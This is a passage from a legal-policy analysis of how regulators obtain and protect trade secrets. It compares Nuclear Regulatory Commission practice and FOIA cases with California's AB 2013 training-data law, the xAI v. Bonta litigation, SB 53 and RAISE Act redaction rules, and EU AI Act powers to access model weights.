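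Companies that tried to influence the NRC's general rules had less protection, because the agency would always publish a secret that formed the basis of a final rule. Gibbons thought this was fair because a company could decline to volunteer the information. The NRC would then need a court to enforce a subpoena, and the judge could weigh the interests before anyone saw the secret.

The court also held that a release under the NRC's regulation would be "authorized by law" and so would not violate the Trade Secrets Act. That holding would probably survive *Chrysler*, decided two years later, because Gibbons had already found that the Atomic Energy Act authorized the NRC to make the regulation.

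Gibbons called the takings argument "fanciful" in most situations, because the government has not taken information that a company volunteers to get a profitable licence. Justice Blackmun cited this passage in *Monsanto* and used nearly the same words about pesticide registration. *Horne*, the raisin decision, does little to weaken this reasoning for reactors, because they are at least as hazardous as pesticides. However, Gibbons suspected that the government would have to pay if a court forced a company to produce its secrets.

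In 1977 a licence applicant that lost its request for secrecy could take the document back before publication, and Gibbons cited this as a safeguard. Under the present rule, the NRC no longer returns a document after refusing to withhold it. An owner can ask for a document back at other times, but the NRC will keep it if it forms part of the basis for an official decision or if someone has requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. The owner's main protection now is to sue before the publication date.

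According to ELR's *General Elec. Co. v. NRC*, the NRC decided to release an internal General Electric document that it had obtained under subpoena during a licensing hearing. In 1984, the federal appeals court in Chicago held that the agency had apparently broken neither the Freedom of Information Act nor its own rules, but sent the dispute back because the agency had barely explained its decision. A secret that a company gives up for one hearing can therefore become an agency record that anyone may request.

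### How the NRC checks a secret design

For important accident analyses, NRC staff or a national laboratory under contract often check the vendor's predictions independently by running confirmatory calculations. They build a separate computer model of the reactor from the vendor's dimensions, materials and test data, and run it in the NRC's own software. One program, TRACE, simulates how water and steam move through a reactor when something goes wrong. If the peak fuel temperature it calculates differs much from the vendor's, the staff ask the vendor to explain the difference.

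This method requires detailed design information but not the vendor's software, though the NRC can get that too. Appendix K to its reactor licensing rules, which dates from 1974, requires vendors to document the equations and assumptions they use to calculate whether emergency cooling will work and, if the agency asks, to provide a complete listing of each computer program. Reactor vendors had been subject to this requirement for about 40 years when the CFTC proposed a similar one for trading firms.

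Regulators could not easily apply the confirmatory method to AI. The physics of a reactor is well understood, so an outsider with the right measurements can predict its behaviour without owning one. But nobody can work out how an AI model will behave from a description of its architecture and training. To check a developer's safety results independently, a regulator would have to run the model.

NRC staff can also study a vendor's documents without collecting them. In a regulatory audit, they read internal calculations at the vendor's office or in an online reading room that the vendor controls. If the staff need a document to support their decision, the applicant must formally submit it, and the rules on affidavits and public release then apply. Audits keep many secret documents out of the government's files, but the public record can therefore omit material that shaped the staff's questions.

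Since the late 1970s, the NRC has stationed full-time resident inspectors at operating plants, normally at least two per plant. The plant's owner must give them office space and the same access as regular employees, subject to safety and security checks, and employees may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The NRC limits how long inspectors may stay at one plant so that they don't grow too close to the people they oversee. Inspectors mostly examine the plant's condition and its operators' conduct, so their work puts a vendor's design secrets at much less risk than a published report would.

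### Opponents in licensing hearings

People who live near a proposed plant, or an environmental group that represents them, can ask for a hearing to oppose its licence. To take part, they must show that the plant could affect them and raise a specific dispute about the application, which is difficult if the relevant analysis is secret. Since 2008, the NRC's hearing notices have typically given potential opponents ten days to request access to such material, and the staff decide whether each requester has a real need for it.

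Under section 2.390, withholding a document from the public does not affect the right of people "properly and directly concerned" to inspect it. The NRC can let the parties to a hearing see a trade secret under a protective order, and can give contractors or officials of other agencies access under a similar agreement. The judges can close the hearing when someone presents the secret as evidence. If the agency later decides that the public should have the information, it also publishes the transcript of the closed session.

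Disclosure to an environmental group is less dangerous than disclosure to a competitor, because the group has no reactor business that could benefit. But the group may have a strong political reason to publish what it sees, and it will usually have to rely on hired engineers, some of whom may also work for rival vendors. A protective order can address this by naming who may read the material.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations and streamline public hearings. In response, the agency issued *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), which concerns the hearings that the Atomic Energy Act requires for certain applications even if nobody objects. Uncontested hearings have no opposing party who would need a protective order, so the rule does not directly affect opponents' access to trade secrets.

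### Critical Mass and voluntary safety reports

Some organizations also give the NRC sensitive information voluntarily. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the power companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which collects reports of equipment failures and other incidents and sends the lessons to its members. In 1982 it agreed to give the NRC copies too. According to the D.C. Circuit (1991), INPO did so on the understanding that nobody would pass them on without its consent.

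In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign run by Public Citizen, requested the INPO reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused, citing Exemption 4. Under *National Parks* (1974), then the leading case, commercial information was confidential only if its release would make it harder for the government to get such information in the future or would cause the owner substantial competitive harm. The reports did not obviously meet either condition, because the NRC could have compelled the companies to supply the information and many of them had little competition. A trial judge twice ruled for the NRC, and an appeals panel disagreed each time.

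The full D.C. Circuit then reheard the case and ruled 7 to 4 for the NRC in August 1992. According to the Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992), the majority kept the *National Parks* test for information that a company must supply, but held that information supplied voluntarily would be exempt if the company does not customarily release it to the public.

The majority reasoned that the government's interest depends on whether a submission is voluntary or compulsory. If an agency publishes voluntary reports, companies can stop sending them. Companies cannot withhold compulsory reports, but they may write them less carefully if they expect publication, so the government's interest there is in keeping them reliable.

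Critical Mass warned that agencies and industries could use this distinction to hide information, by agreeing that companies would "volunteer" what the agency had power to demand. The majority answered that the Freedom of Information Act does not oblige an agency to use its powers in the way that maximizes disclosure. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected in dissent that courts would no longer check whether a company's custom of secrecy was reasonable. The risk that information would be hidden was real, but the reports may well have been more candid because INPO controlled who saw them, and the NRC kept its power to order the companies to report directly.

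The Department of Justice's *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4* (1993) advised agencies to decide whether a submission was voluntary by looking at the submission itself, not at whether the company had chosen to enter the activity. Nobody has to apply for a reactor licence, but the information that an applicant must supply is still compulsory. A submission remains voluntary if the agency could have demanded it but did not. Under this guidance, an AI developer that shared safety test results by agreement would have made a voluntary submission, as INPO did, while one that filed the same results to meet a licensing rule would have made a compulsory one.

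### Argus Leader and the 2025 rule change

The Supreme Court removed most of the practical difference between voluntary and compulsory submissions in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamps. After a trial, a judge found the predicted competitive harm too speculative and ordered the department to release the figures. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by 6 votes to 3 (SCOTUSblog, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*).

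Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning of private or secret and rejected the competitive harm test because it does not appear in the statute. He also saw no good reason to define the word differently for voluntary and compulsory submissions. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Ginsburg and Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would still have required some genuine harm to the owner's business. The Department of Justice's guide to the Act cites trial courts in Washington that now apply the *Critical Mass* test of customary secrecy to compulsory submissions too.

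The Court did not decide whether the government must also have promised secrecy. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* says that a promise can be implied, for example by an agency's long practice of protecting similar records. It adds that information loses its confidential status on submission if the agency has given notice that it will publish it. A requester would have only a weak argument that section 2.390 is such a notice. The rule warns companies that the NRC will balance their interests against the public's, but this means only that the NRC may publish, and the agency has long withheld designs.

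Until November 2025, the fifth factor in section 2.390 was whether publication would substantially harm the owner's competitive position, given the value of the information, the cost of developing it and how easily others could duplicate it. NRC's *Streamlining Select Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2025) deleted that factor, citing *Argus Leader*, which was decided six years earlier. The change took effect immediately, and the NRC did not ask for public comment because it regarded the change as procedural.

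Companies still have good reasons to explain how publication would hurt them. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025) points out that the affidavit must still describe the harm, and that the NRC must still weigh the owner's competitive position against the public interest. Since 2016, the Freedom of Information Act has also allowed an agency to withhold an exempt record only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. The federal appeals court in New York held in *Seife v. FDA* (2022) that, for Exemption 4, this means harm to the owner's commercial or financial interests. The 2016 requirement therefore brings back a milder form of the test that the Supreme Court had rejected. The NRC's notice did not discuss this requirement.

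### Secrets that an owner may not reveal

A vendor can waive commercial secrecy at any time, for example by publishing its fuel design, licensing it to a rival or failing to mark a page as proprietary. Nuclear law also contains secrecy rules that protect public safety and national security, and a vendor cannot waive these rules even for information it produced.

The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that can fuel them, and the use of that material to produce energy. This information is secret from the moment someone creates it, even in a private laboratory, unless the government has declassified it. The government declassified most information about civilian power reactors decades ago, but much of the technology for enriching uranium remains secret. In 2001 the Department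 of Energy declared that some of the information an Australian company, Silex Systems, had generated about its laser enrichment process was Restricted Data, so the company could no longer decide who in the United States could see that information.

Congress created a separate category, Safeguards Information, in 1980. It covers the detailed security arrangements that protect nuclear plants and materials from theft and sabotage, such as guard deployments and alarm locations. It is not classified, but only people with a background check and a demonstrated need to know may see it. A plant operator faces civil or criminal penalties if it publishes the protected parts of a security plan it wrote itself.

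The NRC does not apply its balancing test to security plans or Restricted Data. In a licensing hearing, an opponent's engineer can read a vendor's trade secrets after signing a promise of confidentiality, but would have to pass a background check to read a security plan and would need a security clearance to see Restricted Data. Commercial value does not matter either. A document with no commercial value can be Restricted Data, and its owner cannot get it released by showing that no competitor would want it.

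Section 2.390 treats correspondence about a plant's physical security as commercial information, even if it is neither classified nor Safeguards Information and would not help a competitor. The NRC can therefore withhold it under an exemption meant for business secrets, although the purpose is to protect the plant.

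## Training data summaries: xAI v. Bonta

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) requires AI developers to post summaries of their training data on their own websites. No agency reviews the information first, whereas the agencies that license medicines and reactors receive a company's secrets and then decide what the public may see. The governor signed the law in September 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. On December 29, 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The law does not cover model weights, but the lawsuit applies the arguments of the pesticide and tobacco cases to an AI developer's secrets.

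### What developers must publish

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use, even if the system is free. It has no exception for small companies or open-weight models, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The developer must post a "high-level summary" before releasing a system, and must post again before each substantial modification, such as fine-tuning that materially changes the system's performance. The summary has to address twelve topics, which fall into four groups:

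- Origin: the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them.
- Contents: the types of data and the number of data points, and whether the datasets include personal information, aggregate consumer information, or material under copyright, trademark or patent.
- Use: how the datasets serve the system's purpose, whether the developer cleaned or processed them and why, and whether it used synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble real data.
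- Dates: when the developer collected the data and when it first used them.

A developer can answer several of these with a yes or no and give the number of data points as a range. However, the list is open-ended, because the summary must include these topics but is not "limited to" them.

The law does not require developers to publish model weights, system architecture or the full contents of their datasets, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. The law also does not mention training code. The closest topic it covers is data cleaning, which a developer can describe without showing any code. An illustrator who suspects that Grok trained on her drawings may learn which sources xAI used and when it collected the data, but the law does not expressly entitle her to a searchable list of works.

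An earlier version of the bill, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), would have required sample values from the datasets and a description of any cleaning. The Legislature removed both requirements, which were among those that came closest to revealing a developer's methods. It did not add an exception for trade secrets, although the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, had warned that disclosure could reveal "important business information and strategies" and the committee's own staff had called training data "the veritable secret sauce" of AI systems. The law exempts only systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely to operate aircraft, and defence or national security systems available only to a federal entity.

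The law also covers systems released since January 1, 2022, more than two years before the bill was introduced. The Senate version would have let developers document older systems using information reasonably available to them, but the final text has no such allowance.

AB 2013 sets no penalties, but the attorney general can enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. The state's Justice Department has requested money to enforce it.

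### xAI's constitutional claims

In January 2026, xAI asked a federal court to stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued (*Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). It claimed trade secrets in the sources and sizes of its datasets and in its methods of cleaning and refining them. As an example, xAI said that most developers train legal models on court websites, but one that also uses less obvious sources may build a better model, and a rival who learned of those sources could quickly acquire the same material. xAI said it protects such information with confidentiality agreements and limits access by role and time.

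xAI's boldest claim is that the law is a per se taking. The company relies on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that California took growers' property by giving union organisers a right to enter their land. The Court considered the right to exclude others so basic to ownership that it did not apply the *Penn Central* test. In *Monsanto*, the Court described the same right as central to a trade secret, so xAI argues that forced publication must also be a per se taking.

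This argument differs from the "total wipeout" argument that failed in *Stolfi*, but the Supreme Court's use of the *Penn Central* factors in *Monsanto* counts against both. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) reports knowing of no successful per se claim over a trade secret, and adds that publication destroys a secret, whereas a typical taking transfers property to someone else. xAI replies that its competitors would receive the information and use it.

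The company also claims a taking under *Penn Central*. It says it began investing in its datasets in early 2023, almost a year before the bill appeared, and expected state and federal trade secret law to protect them. On the character of the government's action, xAI points out that Oregon's officials had to decide case by case whether the public needed a trade secret disclosed, while AB 2013 requires every developer to publish and gives them no way to mark information as confidential.

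That distinguishes the case from *Stolfi*, but the expectations argument is weaker for xAI's newer models. The company released Grok-1 and Grok-2 before the governor signed the law, and Grok-3 and Grok-4 afterwards. Under *Monsanto*, a company that goes ahead after a legislature has announced its terms can hardly claim to have expected better ones. xAI's best response is that it may have gathered some of the data for the later models before the law existed. For the earlier models, California can say that disclosure is a condition of selling in the state, but as Hattingh concedes, a developer cannot go back and stay out of the market in 2023.

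xAI's third claim is that the law compels speech. It argues for strict scrutiny because the law dictates what developers must say and, in its view, discriminates by viewpoint. The exemptions favour certain purposes, and xAI contends that the state wants to expose biased training data in order to influence what models say. Even under a more lenient test, it argues, the law fails because consumers learn more from reports of how a model performs than from a list of its inputs.

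Finally, xAI claims that the law is unconstitutionally vague because it does not define "dataset" or "data point" and does not make clear whether a high-level summary should be "100 words or 100 pages". The law also refers in one place to data used to "train" a system and in another to data used in its "development", which may be a much larger category.

### Why the district court refused an injunction

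Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's motion for a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. A company seeking one must normally show that it is likely to win, and Bernal found that xAI had not shown this on any of its claims, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

xAI did establish its right to sue. It had posted a brief disclosure the day after filing the case and did not want to say more, while California would not rule out enforcing the law against it. Bernal considered that a credible threat.

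The takings claim failed because xAI said more about the industry than about its own data and methods. In its complaint, xAI acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping data and argued that the remaining differences matter. But it did not allege that its own datasets were unique or unusually large or small, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. The Ninth Circuit requires trade secret owners to identify their secrets precisely enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but criticised xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported.

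A company must describe a trade secret to protect it in court. Courts routinely let litigants file such descriptions under seal, so xAI can still supply the missing detail. A developer resisting an order to hand over weights would have less trouble meeting this requirement, since it could identify the secret by naming the file.

The speech claim was closer. Bernal saw AB 2013 as requiring developers to speak directly to the public, which under *Stolfi* generally triggers strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. He concluded that the summaries probably are commercial speech, because they help people choose between companies' models. He therefore applied the Supreme Court's intermediate test from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), as Judge Koh did.

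Bernal thought it "strained credulity" to say that no consumer could learn anything useful from information about training data. He was less sure whether the law demanded more than necessary, because neither side had yet developed the evidence. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes his conclusion that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", which falls short of a likelihood.

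Judge Bernal also rejected the viewpoint argument. xAI had quoted a phrase about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases" as evidence of the state's motive, but the phrase came from a letter by the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill. Bernal was right about the letter, although the Senate committee's staff had themselves written that transparency "helps identify and mitigate biases". Identifying bias is still very different from dictating a model's opinions, and the statute does not require developers to change their data.

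On vagueness, Bernal noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty. An open-ended list can still give fair warning. He left harder questions, such as how the law treats systems that incorporate another developer's model, for a company that has such a system.

### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and Bernal paused his own proceedings until the appeal ends. The company's opening brief called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reported in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), xAI argued that the state had asserted only "consumer curiosity", which Bernal had acknowledged was not enough, and that he had then speculated that California might prove something better later. This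 is probably xAI's strongest point. Under *Central Hudson* the state has to justify its law, so gaps in the evidence should count against California.

California answered in July that the law requires factual information to help consumers choose between models, which it called "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). The state added that xAI still had not identified a specific secret the law would make it reveal. In September, xAI replied that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

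Much of the argument is about which First Amendment test applies. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, xAI, now called SpaceXAI, wants strict scrutiny, while California and its supporters want a more lenient standard than the one Bernal used. That standard comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, and lets a state require factual, uncontroversial disclosures that reasonably relate to a legitimate interest and are not unduly burdensome. In LawAI's account, xAI wants to limit the *Zauderer* standard to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a commercial transaction. xAI's reasoning could also threaten AI safety disclosure laws and common financial and environmental disclosure laws.

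Several outside groups filed briefs supporting California on July 22. One came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, with almost 30 co-signatories, including First Amendment scholars and child safety organisations. The brief, *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026), argues that commercial speech includes more than offers to buy and sell. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University also sided with the state, although its usual concern is government interference with speech. The institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises its argument that a few large companies control what the public knows about AI systems, and that laws requiring accurate product information help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

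The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI and referred to the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). But Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. This is a hard question for California because almost any fact about a product might help somebody compare it with another, so the consumer's interest alone sets no limit. A limit would have to come from the First Amendment tests, which restrict excessive or burdensome demands, or from the Takings Clause when the information is a genuine secret.

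As of November 28, the court had not published a decision, and developers must comply with the statute in the meantime. The judges are reviewing only the refusal of a temporary injunction, so xAI could still return to Bernal with better evidence if California wins. The Supreme Court could also change the relevant law first, if it agrees to hear the drug industry's petition in *Stolfi*, which xAI supports.

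### What the published summaries reveal

OpenAI's summary covers its systems together and sorts the data into broad groups: public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI's own disclosure is similarly broad, with groups including public internet data and third-party material. Hattingh puts Anthropic's published summary alongside OpenAI's and thinks it would be highly unusual for information at that level of detail to be a trade secret. For example, a developer can say that it filters its data without revealing the filter.

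Mondaq argues that because two close competitors complied without suing, xAI has to explain why its situation is different. That is a fair point, but the competitors' compliance shows only that they were comfortable with what they chose to publish. California may still decide that the law requires more. The state has refused to rule out action over xAI's summary, so it is also unsettled whether the competitors' summaries are sufficient.

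The level of detail required probably matters more to the takings claim than any of the doctrine. If a paragraph of general categories is enough, developers would lose little and the public would learn little that it could not have guessed. If California insists on named sources and dataset sizes, the summaries would be useful to both researchers and rivals, and xAI's claim would be much stronger. California's brief emphasises how general the required descriptions are, which helps the state in court but may make it harder to demand more detail later.

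### Redaction under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

By contrast, two later laws let developers withhold trade secrets from what they must publish. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, require developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a document must describe and justify the redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the unredacted version for five years.

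These laws demand information that is arguably more sensitive than anything in AB 2013, yet Hattingh considers them safer from a takings challenge. A developer that can remove its trade secrets from what it discloses has little basis for a takings claim, and the public has a more obvious interest in avoiding mass casualties than in knowing where a dataset came from.

There are good reasons to allow redaction. A safety document may describe a test that took months to develop, or a weakness that an attacker could exploit. Developers also decide much of what these documents contain, and they might write less if they had to publish every word. The majority in *Critical Mass* had a similar concern about compulsory reports to the NRC.

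In September 2025, Hattingh examined four state bills, including the drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Hattingh accepted that some redaction was necessary but objected that nobody could effectively contest it. New York's draft allowed the attorney general and the state's homeland security division to request the unredacted document, but did not say what they could do with it. California's draft did not give the attorney general the right to request it.

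This creates two problems. First, a company may redact information that is not really secret, since the definition is broad and nobody will test the claim. The drug makers' many claims in Oregon suggest that companies will take advantage of this. Second, even honest redactions could leave readers unable to judge whether a safety test is any good. If a rival could reconstruct a new test from its basic premise, the developer could lawfully remove the whole description.

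Hattingh proposes two changes. First, a developer could not redact a trade secret that the public needs to be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them, though legislators could still list particular items, such as model weights, that would always be exempt. Second, the developer would send its redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could challenge them after giving the company a chance to respond and suggest another way of conveying the information. Federal law on hazardous chemicals already lets the government test trade secret claims and lets members of the public petition for a review. The NRC's affidavits serve much the same purpose.

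### Whether redaction binds the state later

Hattingh thinks legislators should adopt the limit now, even if they never create the procedure, because of how courts apply the Takings Clause. Monsanto's protection rested on an explicit promise, but the tobacco companies won in Massachusetts without one. Hattingh attributes their win to a long legal tradition of letting them keep their recipes. A state that lets AI developers redact every trade secret for several years could therefore be creating evidence for developers to use against a stricter law.

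*Monsanto* also limits this risk, because a new law can set the terms for whatever comes after it. A state that tightened its redaction rules in 2028 might owe compensation for developers' earlier secrets, but it could apply the new rules to later models. Safety documents go out of date quickly, so the state would often lose little by leaving the old ones alone. Permission to redact is also weaker than the pesticide guarantee, because a developer that redacts a document under SB 53 keeps the secret to itself.

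Hattingh's proposed limit would still be useful, because a clear warning in the statute is cheaper than a lawsuit over what developers expected. But the procedure would place every leading developer's unredacted safety documents in the attorney general's files, where a breach like the one at the European Medicines Agency could expose them all. The proposal does not address this risk. Officials could avoid most of it by reading the redacted passages on the developer's premises, as NRC staff do when they audit a reactor vendor.

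## EU powers to demand access, and trade agreements that limit demands for source code

California's training data law makes developers publish information. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives regulators much deeper access to AI systems but requires them to keep most of what they learn confidential. The Commission's rules for applying the Act list model weights among the things officials may ask to examine. Trade agreements restrict some official demands for source code, but governments negotiated most of them before model weights became a concern.

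### High-risk systems: data first, source code last

The Act's most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. National regulators called market surveillance authorities enforce most of these requirements. Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Article 74*, the company behind a high-risk system must give these authorities full access to the system's documentation and the data used to train, validate and test it, as far as they need it for their work. Where appropriate, officials can use a secure remote connection.

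Paragraph 13 sets stricter conditions for access to source code. The authority must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted tests and audits based on the company's data and documents, or found them insufficient. These conditions don't apply to training data, although xAI and other developers consider their datasets valuable secrets. This is probably because the Act sets quality standards for the data itself, which officials can hardly check without seeing it.

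These powers have had little practical effect so far. Article 74 has applied since August 2, 2026, but a 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They now start on December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, an authority cannot meet the first condition for seeing source code, because it has no requirements to test the system against. Even then, most systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly.

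The amendment also moved oversight of products such as ChatGPT and Claude from national authorities to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for advanced AI. Under the Commission's *Article 75*, the Office has sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, the Office can use the Article 74 powers through a simple request, which a company may decline, or through a binding decision.

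The AI Office's inspectors can also enter a company's premises in the EU and copy "books, data and other records". Weights stored there would fit the ordinary meaning of "data", so this may be the clearest power in the Act to copy them. But inspectors would need a reason connected with the system's compliance, and many developers keep their weights outside the EU or on another company's premises.

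A company that defies a binding decision risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office can add daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover until the company complies. False or misleading answers carry a maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1 percent.

### General-purpose models

Two other articles apply to general-purpose models themselves, which can perform many kinds of tasks and which other companies can build on. Under Article 91, the European Commission can request the technical documentation that the Act requires developers to prepare, along with any other information it needs to assess their compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines.

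Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model directly after consulting a board of national representatives. The Office can do this to check a developer's compliance if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also do so to investigate the systemic risks of the most capable models, such as the risk that one could help someone build a weapon. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and may request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API, or application programming interface, lets outside software send a model questions and receive its answers.

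Article 92 does not require the Commission to try other forms of access before demanding source code. The Commission must find the developer's information inadequate before it evaluates compliance, but not before it investigates systemic risk. This difference is defensible, since a dangerous model could do harm while officials tried less intrusive methods. It also gives the developers with the most valuable secrets the weakest procedural protection.

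A developer that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. A company that fears a leak and values its weights at far more than that might prefer to pay, but the Commission can also restrict the model's sale in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, which would cost most developers more than a fine.

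Duties for developers of general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Developers have until August 2, 2027, to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

### Whether the powers reach weights and training code

Article 92 of the EU AI Act mentions source code but not weights. The Commission filled this gap in July 2026 with detailed rules on how it will conduct evaluations. Article 2 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists "access to source code" and "access to model weights" separately among the things the Commission may request. It also lists access to the infrastructure that hosts the model and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Officials may request every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, as well as access beyond that.

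No court has considered this list, but if a developer challenged it in the EU's General Court, the court would probably accept it. An implementing regulation may supply the details of a statute but may not add powers that the statute did not grant, and a developer could argue that the phrase "including source code" does not cover weights. However, Article 92 gives the Commission access to the model, and weights are the main component of any model. The Act's exemption for open-source developers also refers to a model's "parameters, including the weights", so legislators knew that a model contains them.

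Whether the Commission could demand a copy is much less clear. The regulation refers to access, and it requires each request to specify the technical means and conditions and to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. An evaluator who wants to fine-tune a model to see whether its safeguards can be removed needs to change the weights, but can do that on the developer's computers. Developers may not impose constraints that "materially impede" an evaluation. A limit on how fast data can leave their systems, like Anthropic's, should therefore be lawful as long as evaluators can work with the weights on those systems.

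A more worrying provision for developers lets the Commission require them to switch off any logging that would track what evaluators do, to the extent that the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. The reason is sound, since a developer that saw the test questions could train its next model to pass them. But security staff use the same logs to detect theft, so the owner may be unable to monitor for it when outsiders have the closest access to the weights.

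Training code is easier to demand under Article 91 than under Article 92. Article 92 provides access to the model, and a developer could argue that this excludes the code that trained it, which is not part of the finished model. Article 91 covers any information necessary to assess compliance, and code that filtered the training data could easily qualify.

The powers over high-risk systems cover weights less clearly. Article 74, which sets out national authorities' access, mentions documentation, datasets and source code but not weights. The original Act was more explicit about notified bodies, the private organisations that certify some high-risk systems before sale. After exhausting other reasonable means, they can ask for access to "trained models", including their relevant parameters. Lawmakers evidently understood the difference between code and weights, but gave only certifiers an express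 right to examine the weights. A national authority that wanted to see them would have to rely on its general power to demand technical information about a product.

### Who may see what the regulators collect

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, "including source code". Officials may request only strictly necessary data, and must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it. The article keeps the exceptions in the EU's trade secrets directive, which protect journalists and people who expose wrongdoing in the public interest. Independent experts have the same duty of confidentiality, and the Commission can dismiss an expert whose security is inadequate.

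If the European Commission ever held a copy of a model's weights, Article 78 of the AI Act would require it to delete the copy after the evaluation. This duty is an advantage over American practice. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps a vendor's document if the document helped to justify a decision.

Confidentiality is weaker once the Commission moves towards a fine. A company accused of breaking the Act has a right to see the evidence, some of which may come from competitors. The implementing regulation lets the company's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts read unredacted documents, on condition that they do not share them with their client. This arrangement is much like a protective order in an American lawsuit. An expert who takes a job with the company or another firm in its market within three years after the investigation must tell the Commission.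 In exceptional cases, the Commission can refuse access to a document if disclosure would do more harm than good.

The Commission can also decide that a document is not secret, or that an overriding interest justifies disclosing it. The owner then has one week to object. If the Commission still disagrees, it must issue a reasoned decision and wait at least another week before releasing the document. That gives the owner time to ask the EU's General Court to suspend the release. The companies that challenged the EMA over the release of clinical reports won such suspensions but eventually lost their cases.

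### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dealt with a similar conflict in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a contract to an Austrian customer because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet, which had produced the rating, argued that its method was a trade secret.

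The Court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of how the company had used her data to reach its result. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, because most people would not understand a complex formula. The Court suggested that the company could instead tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

If a company believes that the required explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the individual's and decides how much the individual may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, but the Court ruled that a country cannot decide the outcome of this balancing in advance.

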